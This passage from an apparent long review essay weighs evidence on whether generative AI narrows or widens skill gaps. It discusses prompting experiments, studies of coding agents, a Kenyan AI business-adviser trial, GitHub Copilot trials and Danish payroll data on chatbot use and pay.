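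The gap in points shrinks, but in every row the weaker user still falls short of a perfect result by twice as much as the stronger one. If the shortfall means errors that somebody has to correct, both users make fewer errors with a better model, but the weaker user still makes twice as many as the stronger one.

The experiment gives some support to the prediction that better models narrow the gap, because DALL-E 3 helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. The gain from better prompting did not vary detectably with performance, so people at every level seem to have adapted their prompts.

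Jahani and colleagues write that a more capable model encourages users to put in more effort, but this does not follow from their formula. In the formula, effort rises with the model's capacity only while θs is below e (about 2.7) times k. Above that point, a better model gets the user close enough to the goal that the user is better off stopping sooner. With k at 0.05, the turning point is a θs of about 0.14, and both users in the table put in less effort when the model improves.

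The formula is supposed to explain why people adapt their prompts, but here it has the stronger user putting in less effort with the better model. Quality would reach 0.96 if that user kept up the old effort, but it reaches only 0.9, so the "prompting effect" in the formula is a loss of 0.06. The paper's proofs about who gains most from prompting assume that users mind effort very little, which is exactly when the formula makes the prompting effect negative. Participants in the experiment instead wrote longer prompts. They had to make ten attempts anyway and were competing for a bonus, so they had less reason to stop early than someone at work who just wants the picture. Only the experiment therefore supports the half-and-half result. The formula for Q* is still correct, given its assumptions, and useful for thinking about gaps.

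### Ability with AI and ability alone

The image task required no knowledge except what the picture looked like. Most work requires more, and a person who is good at the work may not be good at doing it with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) tested this using the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and then others with one of two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

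People working alone got 55.5 per cent of questions right, GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and Llama alone got 39 per cent. People improved by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with Llama, even though Llama alone scored lower than the average person. They also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not simply copying its answers. The 32-point difference between the two AI models shrank to about six points when people worked with them.

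Riedl and Weidmann then estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. A model with two separate abilities predicted people's answers better than a model with one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so people who did better alone tended to do better with AI, but only weakly. Among people who had answered twice as many questions alone, which gives a more reliable measure, the correlation was 0.64. The two abilities, though distinct, probably overlap more than the first figure suggests.

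AI also narrowed the differences between people. Riedl and Weidmann report a 59 per cent fall in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation itself fell by only about 35 per cent. They acknowledge that some of the narrowing comes from a limit on how high the best people could score.

Riedl and Weidmann's explanation is that AI can narrow gaps in one skill while widening gaps in another. Being good at the questions mattered about half as much with AI as without it. The part of people's ability with AI that was unrelated to their ability alone had a large effect, especially on questions the AI tended to get right. This is evidence of skill compression and skill amplification in the same group of people. The larger effect on questions the AI tended to get right also conflicts with Jahani and colleagues' formula, in which a more capable model makes skill in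 using it matter less. But Riedl and Weidmann compared easier and harder questions for the same AI, which is only an indirect guide to what happens when a better model replaces an older one.

They also looked for what makes someone good at working with AI. Language models read the users' messages and rated how far each user seemed to work out what the AI knew and needed to be told. Psychologists call the ability to do this with other people theory of mind. Such a user might tell the AI which part of a problem they have already solved, or notice that it has misunderstood the question. People with higher ratings did better with AI but no better alone. People also got better answers from the AI on questions where they did this more than usual.

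This is promising evidence, but not proof, that thinking about the AI's knowledge causes better results. The ratings are based on the prompts, and a clear prompt may get a better answer whatever the user was thinking. The ratings also agreed only moderately with those of human judges, which differed widely from one another. Riedl and Weidmann accept that their design cannot establish the cause.

### Students who taught themselves with ChatGPT

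Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found a similar pattern in a task that lasted days instead of minutes. At Texas A&M University, 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, had to study how large language models work for at least three hours a day for three days. Anand and Idan randomly assigned them to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or any resources except AI, such as textbooks and videos. Students with ChatGPT averaged 56 per cent in the final exam, and the others averaged 48 per cent.

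Students' "AI interaction competence", the ability to write clear prompts, check the answers and refine them, predicted who gained most from ChatGPT. Their university grades and prior knowledge did not. Students with little prior knowledge gained most, but only if they had this competence.

The study's weak point is its measure of competence. The description of the method lists competence among the things students rated in themselves before the study, but in the results Anand and Idan say they inferred it from the students' behaviour. If it was a self-rating, it may partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm for AI, and people who like a tool may study harder with it. The sample is also small for comparing who gains more, and 20 students without AI dropped out, compared with nine who had it. The study modestly supports the idea that skill with AI decides who benefits, but that support would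 be much weaker without Riedl and Weidmann's larger study.

Anand and Idan also tried to help the novices who had ChatGPT. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. A map of the topics to cover, in a recommended order, raised the average mark from 38 to 45 per cent and reduced the spread of marks from 22 points to 14. The students with the least skill in using AI seemed to benefit most. The groups were small and the result could still be due to chance, but it is plausible that a map helps, because novices don't know to ask about topics they haven't heard of.

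### Failures that users do not notice

People can teach themselves to use AI by practising only if they can tell when it has gone wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, examined about 27,000 public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. An AI model rated how fluently each user worked with the chatbot, and other models looked for failures.

Something went wrong in 64 per cent of the most fluent users' conversations and 24 per cent of the least fluent users'. Part of the difference arises because fluent users attempted harder tasks, and they also noticed more of the failures. Among the least fluent users, 86 per cent of failures were "invisible", meaning that the conversation seemed to end well although the answer fell short, compared with 22 per cent among the most fluent. Multiplying these figures gives an invisible failure in about 21 of every 100 conversations for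 the least fluent users and 14 for the most fluent.

This pattern comes partly from how fluency was measured. The AI rated people as fluent partly because they questioned and refined its answers, and questioning an answer makes its failures visible. Experienced Claude users succeed slightly more often than newcomers, but the finding still suggests that practice may not be enough, because people can't learn from errors they never discover.

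### What can people learn?

The wording of prompts seems fairly easy to improve. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compared people's raw prompts with versions improved by a simple checklist, on four types of task and three AI systems. It reports that the checklist versions scored highest and usually needed only one message. An employer could print such a checklist on a card or build it into the tool.

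Professional experience does not necessarily make people better at using AI. *Prompt Coach* (2026) describes a test in which software developers' prompts scored an average of 63 out of 100, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with years of experience. The scores were another AI model's ratings of the prompts, and did not measure whether the resulting code worked.

Short lessons may raise confidence faster than skill. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, gave a 45-minute lesson with practice to some of 55 engineering students. Test scores rose by 10.8 percentage points among students who had the lesson and 1.1 points in the control group, but the sample was so small that this difference could be chance. Confidence in prompting rose by 35.4 points with the lesson and 21.9 without it, a statistically significant difference. Extra confidence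 is risky if it makes people check less. At Boston Consulting Group, consultants who had a prompting lesson did worse than other GPT-4 users on the task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

Another approach is to prescribe how people work with AI. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 388 employees of Gap Inc., the clothing retailer. Everyone had Microsoft Copilot and worked in pairs, with 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. Half the pairs worked as they liked. The rest had to discuss the plan on a video call, then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript.

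| | Free choice of method | Set procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average mark out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length | 740 words | 454 words |

The procedure seems to have hurt performance. In many pairs, the partners couldn't connect with each other, but even the pairs that followed the procedure as intended averaged 12.5. Farach and colleagues suggest that coordinating took time that the other pairs spent on the plan, and that Copilot, which drafted from the conversation alone, lacked information about the company.

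It is uncertain how much harm the set procedure did. All the pairs with free choice worked in the morning and all those with the set procedure worked in the afternoon, so tiredness may have played a part. The AI that marked the plans also tended to give longer ones higher marks, and adjusting for length reduces the difference from 5.0 marks to 3.3. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness could explain the whole gap only if its effect were about three times as large as the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research. The procedure is therefore unlikely to have helped, though a version with working video links and more time might do better.

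Later the same day, employees worked alone on replies to colleagues' concerns about AI. Before this, the afternoon group had training that encouraged them to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", while the morning group had ordinary training in its features. The afternoon group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the morning group 17.3, a difference that could be chance. More of the afternoon group got full marks (77 per cent against 62), but Farach and colleagues chose that comparison after seeing that 68 per cent of all documents had the maximum score. More than half of the afternoon group handed in nothing, compared with 37 per cent of the morning group. Because the test was too easy and too many people left, the results don't show whether the training worked.

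Checking AI's work may be the hardest AI skill to teach, because it depends on knowing the subject. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company, from designers to data scientists, spend 30 minutes building a model to predict which employees will leave a company. They all used the same AI *agent*, a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code, with little supervision.

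The task contained a trap, because the data did not record who had left. This was in the instructions. An agent given only the instructions would make up a proxy for leaving from some of the data and then "predict" that proxy from the same data. The resulting model seemed over 90 per cent accurate, but the figure was meaningless. Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed, although four had above-average expertise in data science.

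Novices completed about 15 percentage points more of the task than experts, because they tended to paste the instructions into the agent and accept its output. Experts more often explored the data and steered the agent, and they ran out of time. But experts correctly answered 51 per cent of the questions about their own work, compared with 22 per cent for novices. Some experts who left everything to the agent understood none of the work.

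People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results and more satisfied, but graders did not rate their work any higher. Novices also overestimated how closely they supervised the agent. Before the session, participants rated their usual involvement when working with an agent on a five-point scale, and novices rated themselves on average about one point higher than what the researchers observed.

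As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the study can suggest patterns but not establish them, because it had only 20 participants from one company, a half-hour limit and self-rated expertise. The time limit probably made careful work look worse than it would in a real job, where a flawed model might do far more harm than a late one. Even so, a lesson in prompting would not have helped the novices find the trap, because they needed to understand how a predictive model can look accurate when it isn't.

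### Do AI agents need more skill or less?

Agents reduce the skill needed to produce something that works. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computing students to build a small web game. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and the rest had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. With the chatbot, students who had done better in a coding quiz built better games. With the agent, the quiz score made no difference, because nearly everyone built a good game.

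Students who used the agent understood their own code much less well, scoring more than 0.8 SD lower on questions about it. Those who had done better in the quiz understood more, whichever tool they had used. Everyone then had to add features to their game with only the chatbot. Students who had used the agent did not do much better, even though they started with better code. An employer would see skill compression in the first version of the game, but not in the students' ability to maintain it.

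The chatbot in this study would not write more than five lines of code at a time, so it was much less useful than an ordinary one. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much an agent adds for someone who already uses an ordinary chatbot.

Agents do not help everyone straight away. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a two-day test in which industry developers tried an agent on real robotics tasks. They finished no more tasks, worked no faster and produced no better functionality than without AI. Their inexperience with agents was a major factor. By the second day, the agent's disadvantage in code quality and readability had shrunk, but most of its disadvantage in functionality remained.

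The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of those about how to do it. Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, so an accountant who has never written code but knows exactly which rules a program must enforce counts as an expert.

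| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence of success, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and deep expertise added little more. That is encouraging for training, because working knowledge is much easier to teach than mastery. Being a programmer mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34 per cent succeeded on the strict measure when the user had a software job, compared with 29 per cent when the user had another job.

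Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value. The main problem remains that a competent person can look like a novice when a session goes badly, because Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely users gave directions and who corrected whom. People also choose whether to use Claude Code, and novices who do are probably keener than most novices.

The findings for agents are consistent with each other if skill in using AI has several parts. Agents need fewer and less detailed requests, but people still have to choose the task and judge the result, and they have more to judge. In Anthropic's data, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. An expert who can check 3,200 words gains a great deal from the extra output, but a novice who can't may only get a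 larger piece of work with the mistakes still in it.

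## Field trials where people choose whether and how to use AI

In a field trial, people get an AI tool and carry on with their own work. They decide whether to open it, what to ask and which answers to act on. This is much closer to what happens when a capable model becomes cheap than an experiment with a set task is.

A 2023 trial in Kenya best shows how much people's decisions about using AI matter. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave small-business owners a free AI adviser and tracked their sales and profits (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024).

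### A free adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis and colleagues recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés, and most earned between $15 and $340 a month. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year, so the trial provides little evidence about owners with no schooling or no smartphone.

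A lottery gave half of the 640 small-business owners in Kenya an adviser built on GPT-4, with unlimited messages on WhatsApp. Its instructions described small Kenyan businesses, so if an owner asked about raising money, it would suggest relatives and savings groups instead of venture capital. Each answer offered three to five practical suggestions. The other half received business guides from the International Labour Organization. These were close to a placebo, because people rarely read such material. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guides when describing changes to their business.

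About 85 per cent of those who had the adviser sent it at least one message, and the median user sent about nine. Otis and colleagues then surveyed the owners four times over two months and combined their weekly and monthly sales and profits into one index. They had announced in advance that they would compare owners who started above and below the median.

| Owners | Effect of the adviser | Plausible range | Rough equivalent in sales and profits |
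|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 SD | −0.06 to +0.16 | Up 3 to 4% |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 | Down 8% |
| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to +0.38 | Up 15% |

The average effect is too small to tell apart from zero. The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the range of estimates for the gain includes zero. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports that the weaker businesses lost nearly 10 per cent and the stronger owners "may have benefited" by over 15 per cent. The evidence that the adviser affected the two halves differently is fairly strong. Each half had its own comparison group, so the result doesn't share the flaw in the Boston Consulting Group experiment, where the weaker consultants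 would probably have improved anyway.

Two months is a short time to judge a business decision. An advertising campaign costs money immediately but may bring in customers later, so some of the losses might have shrunk with time. The owners also reported their own sales and profits.

It is unclear how new AI was to the owners. According to the first draft of the paper, one-third used ChatGPT at least weekly before the trial, but *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80 per cent had never used any generative AI tool. Either way, the adviser's effect did not differ detectably between owners who had used ChatGPT and those who hadn't.

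### Why the weaker businesses lost money

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues argued that weaker owners brought harder problems, but they later changed their minds about the cause. For the draft, they scored each question by how closely it resembled a description of a business in serious trouble. At the troubled end of the scale, one person wrote that a beauty shop had gone from the best-selling in the area to nearly the last, and another had a competitor using prices to take customers away. Questions at the other end were about growth, such as how a busy cereal shop could serve more people.

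Weaker owners' questions were closer to the troubled end by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a gap that could be due to chance. The explanation is still plausible, because a chatbot can't end a drought or remove a competitor, and acting on its suggestions usually costs money. The researchers dropped it, but reviews, including the one by Imas, still repeat it.

In their messages, owners of weak and strong businesses asked about much the same things and received similar advice. About a fifth of the questions concerned new business ideas and about 15 per cent concerned farming. A program given an owner's questions could not predict whether the business was weak or strong any better than guessing.

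Weaker and stronger owners followed different suggestions. Owners received about two dozen each on average and could act on only a few. Among the weaker owners, 39 per cent of those without the adviser reported offering discounts or advertising, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher among those who had it. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their business. An internet café began renting out gaming accessories, a car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and another owner found a way to get power during blackouts.

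Generic advice can hurt a business. Suppose a car wash charges 200 shillings, spends 120 on each car and washes 100 cars a week, for a weekly profit of 8,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price by a tenth, the profit on each car falls from 80 shillings to 60, and the business needs 134 cars a week to earn as much as before. A discount might still be right for an owner with idle staff and a large margin, but the adviser could judge which case applied only from what the owner typed.

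This second explanation is better than the first but not proven. The increase in discounts and advertising comes from a randomised comparison, but it could plausibly be anything from 1 to 23 points, and nobody tested whether the discounts caused the losses. Only 275 people asked any questions, so failing to find a difference in the questions is weak evidence that there was none. Both explanations could be partly right, since an owner whose customers are leaving has more reason to cut prices.

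This helps explain the contrast with the Argentine experiment, where the assistant's answer was nearly the finished product. In Kenya, the answer was only the start of the work. The researchers suggest giving an AI adviser the business's accounts, or warning users about tactics that destroy margins. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from helping most owners. He may be right, and a 2026 model might well ask about costs before recommending a discount, but the trial tested neither possibility.

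### Coding assistants inside companies

Most of the other field evidence comes from software companies, where programmers' work leaves a detailed record. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. The companies ran the trials to help them decide whether to adopt the tool, and used lotteries to determine who got access, or who got it first. The main measure was the weekly number of pull requests, which are pieces of finished code that programmers submit for colleagues to review.

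| Company | Programmers | Trial began | Change in finished tasks among users | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture, a consulting firm | 320 | July 2023 | +18% | 19 points |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Autumn 2023 | +54% | 43 points |
| Combined | 4,867 in the analysis | | +26% | 10 points |

The well-known 26 per cent gain is a rough estimate. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent, because programmers' output varies enormously from week to week and in most weeks most of them submitted nothing. Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant on its own. Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after a layoff that affected 42 per cent of the participants. The best estimate from that trial is a fall of 39 per cent, with a very wide margin of error, and including it lowers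 the combined gain to 21 per cent.

The gain applies only to programmers who took up Copilot. Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that Cui and colleagues could not read the code itself. Their closest measure of quality was how often the code compiled, meaning that the computer could turn it into a working program. That rate hardly changed at Microsoft and fell by 17 per cent at Accenture.

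Cui and colleagues are often cited as showing that AI helps juniors most, but none of the differences behind that claim is statistically significant. The seniority data come only from Microsoft, where programmers who had joined more recently raised their output by 27 to 39 per cent, depending on the measure, compared with 8 to 13 per cent for longer-serving ones. Programmers in junior posts also gained more than those in senior posts, as did those who had been less productive before the trial. All three differences point the same way, which is some evidence that they are real, but the groups probably overlap heavily, since recent recruits tend to hold junior posts.

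The evidence that newer staff were keener on the tool is much clearer. By the end, 81.6 per cent of newer staff had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1 per cent of the others, and newer staff were more likely to still be using it a month later. Less productive programmers also accepted more of its suggestions.

### Do juniors or seniors gain more?

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of open-source programming, found the opposite pattern. The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code in Python, a popular programming language. Their human-written examples were functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) from 2018, before capable AI existed. To make an AI-written counterpart for each, they had one language model describe the function in English and another write a new function from the description. Given one function of each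 kind, the program would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be by AI about 96 per cent of the time.

The journal *Science* published the final version, Daniotti (2026), in January. It covers more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 per cent of American developers' new Python functions. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37 per cent of their functions and the most experienced developers for 27 per cent. Men and women used it equally, whereas most surveys find a difference.

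Daniotti's team compared each American developer's output with the same person's output at other times. A rise in AI use from zero to 29 per cent was associated with 3.6 per cent more contributions. The whole increase came from experienced developers, whose contributions rose by 6.2 per cent. Early-career developers showed no clear gain, even though they used AI most. In its 2025 draft, the team had not separated the two groups and had reasoned that juniors' heavier use would, other things equal, narrow the gap between them and seniors.

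| Evidence | Less experienced programmers | More experienced programmers | How firm is the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft trial | +27 to 39% | +8 to 13% | Randomised, but could be chance |
| Daniotti, open-source projects | No clear gain | +6.2% | Correlation |
| Chen and Stratton, 500 firms | Slightly smaller gain | Slightly larger gain | Could be chance |
| Google's internal trial, 2024 | Smaller gain | Larger gain | Known here through Imas's summary |

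The findings conflict less once uncertainty is taken into account, because the Microsoft result is compatible with equal gains for both groups. Daniotti's design could overstate the gains, especially for experienced developers, because a developer may use more AI in the same months that a new project makes them busier, and experienced developers are probably more likely to have such projects. The 2025 draft acknowledges that the method is not well suited to identifying causes. Errors in detecting AI-written code, however, probably make the estimated gains too small.

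The settings also differ. A junior developer at Microsoft has passed a hiring process, works on defined tasks and submits code to a reviewer, who is often more senior. Someone new to GitHub may be a student working alone. If a reviewer catches the mistakes in AI-written code, the junior's output can rise while the reviewer does the extra checking, and pull-request counts would include the added output but not the added checking. Daniotti's team thinks that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI's code and find its errors. This resembles the Kenyan result, where nobody was there to stop an owner from following bad advice.

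Heavy reliance on AI may also stop juniors from learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose experiment Imas describes, had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those with AI were no faster on average. Users who handed most of the work to the AI scored below 40 per cent on a test afterwards, while those who asked it for explanations or checked its output did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so weaker learners may have been more likely to delegate.

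So far, the evidence that juniors adopt coding tools more readily is stronger than the evidence that they gain more from them. Juniors probably do gain more where tasks are well defined and a colleague checks the result.

### More code, but not as many more products

Engineers in Chen and Stratton's study did 8.5 per cent more coding with AI tools, but output across the sample did not rise.

Their 8.5 per cent gain may be closer to Cui and colleagues' 26 per cent than it looks. If the figure is an average over everyone at the firms that bought licences, it includes the half of engineers who had still not started using the tools after 18 months. If those engineers gained nothing, the gain among users would be at least 17 per cent. The two studies also measure different things, so this comparison is rough.

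How companies used the time saved may partly explain why output did not follow. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, sorted the descriptions of about 17 million tasks. Before the firms adopted AI, 54 per cent of an engineer's tasks depended on coding and needed little knowledge of the company. That share then rose by one percentage point. Faster coding led to slightly more coding, with no sign of a move towards planning or design. Extra code is worth most to companies that sell software, the only ones where output rose.

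Newer tools have made the same gap much wider. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers and their AI use to compare how three generations of tools affected commits, the separate changes a programmer saves to a project.

| Tools in use | Cumulative rise in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete, such as the original Copilot | 40% |
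| Plus agents that work interactively with the programmer | 140% |
| Plus agents that work on their own | 180% |

A developer who used to save 100 changes would now save 280, but the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent. A new project needs somebody to want it, decide what it should do and test it, and agents don't yet do all of that.

These gains are so much larger than the others that they deserve some suspicion. Demirer and colleagues compared developers who adopted the tools with similar developers, but people often start using a powerful agent because they are about to begin a big project. An agent may also save its work in smaller steps than a person would, which would raise the count without producing anything more. Still, the tools in Cui and colleagues' trials date from 2022 and 2023, and programmers can now hand over whole tasks, so the effect on the amount of code has very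 likely grown. The fall from 180 to 50 per cent is more useful for judging who benefits from cheap AI, because both figures come from the same people. It shows that most of the increase in activity did not lead to more projects.

### What gets people to use AI

Copilot is free to programmers when their employer pays for it, works inside the software they already use and needs no approval from colleagues. Even so, 30 to 40 per cent of the engineers in the three trials did not try it. Cui and colleagues conclude that factors other than access, such as personal preference and the perceived quality of the tool, must matter a lot.

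At Microsoft, an email invited the selected programmers to sign up, and 8.5 per cent did so within two weeks. The company sent two reminders in February 2023, and two weeks later the share was 42.5 per cent. The launch of ChatGPT in the meantime may explain part of the increase, but the increase came soon enough after the reminders for them to have been an important cause. Some people who have access to AI may not use it simply because they did not read an email.

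Accenture did more to support the selected programmers. It gave them a training session and asked managers to encourage them, and about 60 per cent had started using Copilot within a month or two. The comparison group got access in December 2023, and by April 2024 only 24.4 per cent had started, against 69.4 per cent of those selected at the start. Because a lottery created the two groups, this is the best evidence here that support raises use, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from the training, the managers' encouragement or the longer time with the tool. The lesson also doesn't apply neatly to other firms. At Microsoft, the comparison group took up Copilot quickly once it was allowed to, reaching 64 per cent by January 2024 without any of the emails.

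Other evidence on managers is weaker. In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Imas cites, 82 per cent of employees in organisations with supportive leaders used AI regularly, compared with 41 per cent elsewhere, and only a quarter of front-line staff had that support. Leaders probably support AI most where it is already useful, so we can't tell from the survey how much their support adds. Diaz and colleagues came closer to measuring a causal effect in their study of a carmaker, a restaurant chain and a retailer. When a manager whose previous teams often took part in training replaced one whose teams rarely did, the new team's participation rose sharply within weeks. The training was not about AI, but there is little reason to expect managers to matter less for AI training.

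Bailey relays Google's finding that a single training session tripled daily AI use among women in Britain. Tripling could mean a rise from 5 to 15 per cent or from 20 to 60 per cent, which would be very different results. Without a comparison group, the increase could also include growth that was happening anyway and the enthusiasm of women who had chosen to attend. Google also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI. An increase is believable, since Accenture's results also show one, but governments should not base plans on the size Google reports.

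A session like this might work by changing what people think is acceptable. Carvajal and colleagues, whom Imas also cites, studied 595 business students in Norway and found that men were 25 per cent more likely than women to be heavy users of AI. Women were more likely to regard using AI as cheating and less likely to persist when the first attempt failed. The gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for these attitudes. This is a correlation, but a teacher or an employer could address both attitudes in an hour by saying what is allowed and working through a failed first attempt.

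| What people received | What happened to use | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about AI's usefulness for their job (Danish workers) | Little change | Randomised |
| One paid task with ChatGPT (Noy and Zhang) | Twice as likely to use it at work two weeks later | Randomised |
| Access, training and encouragement from managers (Accenture) | 69% had tried it, against 24% of those who got access later | Randomised, but several differences at once |
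| Two reminder emails (Microsoft) | From 8.5% in the first weeks to 42.5% after the emails | Before and after |
| One training session (Google, British women) | Daily use tripled | Company's own finding, reported second-hand |
| Supportive leaders (Boston Consulting Group survey) | 82% regular users, against 41% | Correlation |

Overall, the randomised results favour hands-on practice over information. People may also need protected time to keep using AI, as the collapse of Copilot use in one Microsoft division suggests, but that evidence is Microsoft's own account of a single rollout.

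People who use AI more do not necessarily benefit more. In Kenya, 88.2 per cent of the weaker owners and 84.2 per cent of the stronger ones sent the adviser at least one message, so Otis and colleagues would have recorded a success with both groups if they had measured only uptake.

### What a free subscription can and cannot do

A government or university that buys everyone a subscription removes the price but doesn't change the other steps between having access and benefiting from it. Accenture's comparison group, which had free access and little else, gives a rough idea of what to expect in the first few months. Three-quarters of those programmers had not tried the tool by the spring.

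Free online university courses raised similar hopes a decade ago, but Hansen and Reich found in 2015 that they mostly reached people who were already educated. A course takes weeks of effort before it becomes useful, whereas a chatbot answers the first question in seconds. That may be why weaker and stronger Kenyan owners used the adviser equally, while almost nobody used the free guides. The gap in online courses appeared at enrolment, but the gap among the Kenyan owners appeared later, when they had to decide what to do with the adviser's answers. A free subscription does not help with that decision.

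Counts of accounts or messages can't show whether a free AI subscription scheme works. Its organizers could find out by assigning subscriptions by lottery, or to some regions before others, then recording earnings or output and reporting the results separately for people who started ahead and people who started behind. The Kenyan trial did this with a few hundred people, and the average alone would have hidden the harm to some of them.

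Such schemes are still attractive because they cost little. Holtz estimates that the adviser cost a few dollars per person once it was built. Business training in person usually costs hundreds and raises profits by about 10 per cent on average. An adviser that raised them by 3 or 4 per cent would be good value if the gain is real, which a larger trial could settle. The stronger owners gained about 15 per cent, as much as from the best training programmes. The weaker owners, who got the same free adviser, earned less than they would have without it.

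## Payroll records and company reports

Payroll records cover far more people than a field trial and can show whether AI has changed pay across whole occupations. Denmark's are unusually complete because its tax authorities record every employee's earnings, hours and occupation each month. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked these records to a survey of who uses AI chatbots at work.

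### Danish pay two years after ChatGPT

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers from the 11 occupations in their earlier survey, which include accountants, office clerks, teachers and programmers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. Workers offered the chance of a larger prize were more likely to take part but gave much the same answers as the others. This suggests that the three-quarters or so who ignored the invitation did not use AI very differently from those who responded.

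Employers made a large difference to adoption. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 per cent of workers had used one for work. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93 per cent had.

The researchers then compared users with non-users of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Users earned about 9 per cent more where the employer encouraged use and 4 per cent more where it did not. But they had already earned that much more before the launch, and the gap did not widen afterwards. Economists had a similar argument about office computers. Krueger found in 1993 that people who used a computer at work earned more. DiNardo and Pischke questioned whether computer use was the cause, asking whether pencils had changed the wage structure too.

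By December 2024, using a chatbot had an average effect close to zero on earnings, hourly pay and recorded hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Total hours and wage bills had also changed by about the same amount in workplaces that encouraged chatbots as in those that did not.

Humlum and Vestergaard tested two weaknesses in this comparison. First, people choose whether to use a chatbot, so something else may have held back users' pay just as AI was raising it. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the differences in use that came from employers' policies, and again found no effect. Second, the comparison would miss a fall in pay that AI caused equally for users and non-users in an occupation. However, the 11 occupations together kept a steady share of about 20 per cent of all Danish hours and earnings,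 and 99.5 per cent of non-users said that AI had not affected their pay. A large hidden effect is therefore unlikely, although a fall in one occupation could cancel a rise in another.

The more serious limits are timing and scope. The records end in December 2024, before agents that carry out long tasks were in wide use. Most of these workers negotiate pay once a year, so they had had only about two chances to ask for more. The researchers also had no company accounts for years after 2022, so they could not test whether firms produced more or made larger profits. The study shows that AI had not changed pay or hours much, but it may still have changed output.

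### Heavy users and the people who changed jobs

An average of zero could hide large gains for a few people, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared the pay of several groups with that of non-users. These were people who used a chatbot every day, those who had started within a year of ChatGPT's launch, and those who said it saved them more than an hour on the days they used it. The other groups were workers who reported better or more creative work, and those whose employers provided encouragement, a chatbot and training. None of these groups had gained in pay compared with non-users.

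No single occupation showed a clear effect either. Results were much the same for Danish programmers and marketing staff, who mostly bargain over their own pay, as for teachers, whose pay is set centrally by unions and employers. The estimates for single occupations are less precise than the overall one, so a modest gain in one occupation could have gone unnoticed.

Occupational mobility was the only outcome that changed. By December 2024, chatbot users worked more hours in newly entered occupations than non-users did, by about 4 per cent of a full-time job on average. The link was strongest for IT support and also appeared to some extent for office clerks, jobs that people can enter without a particular qualification. It was absent for teachers and accountants, who need years of study. The earnings of users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish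 employees.

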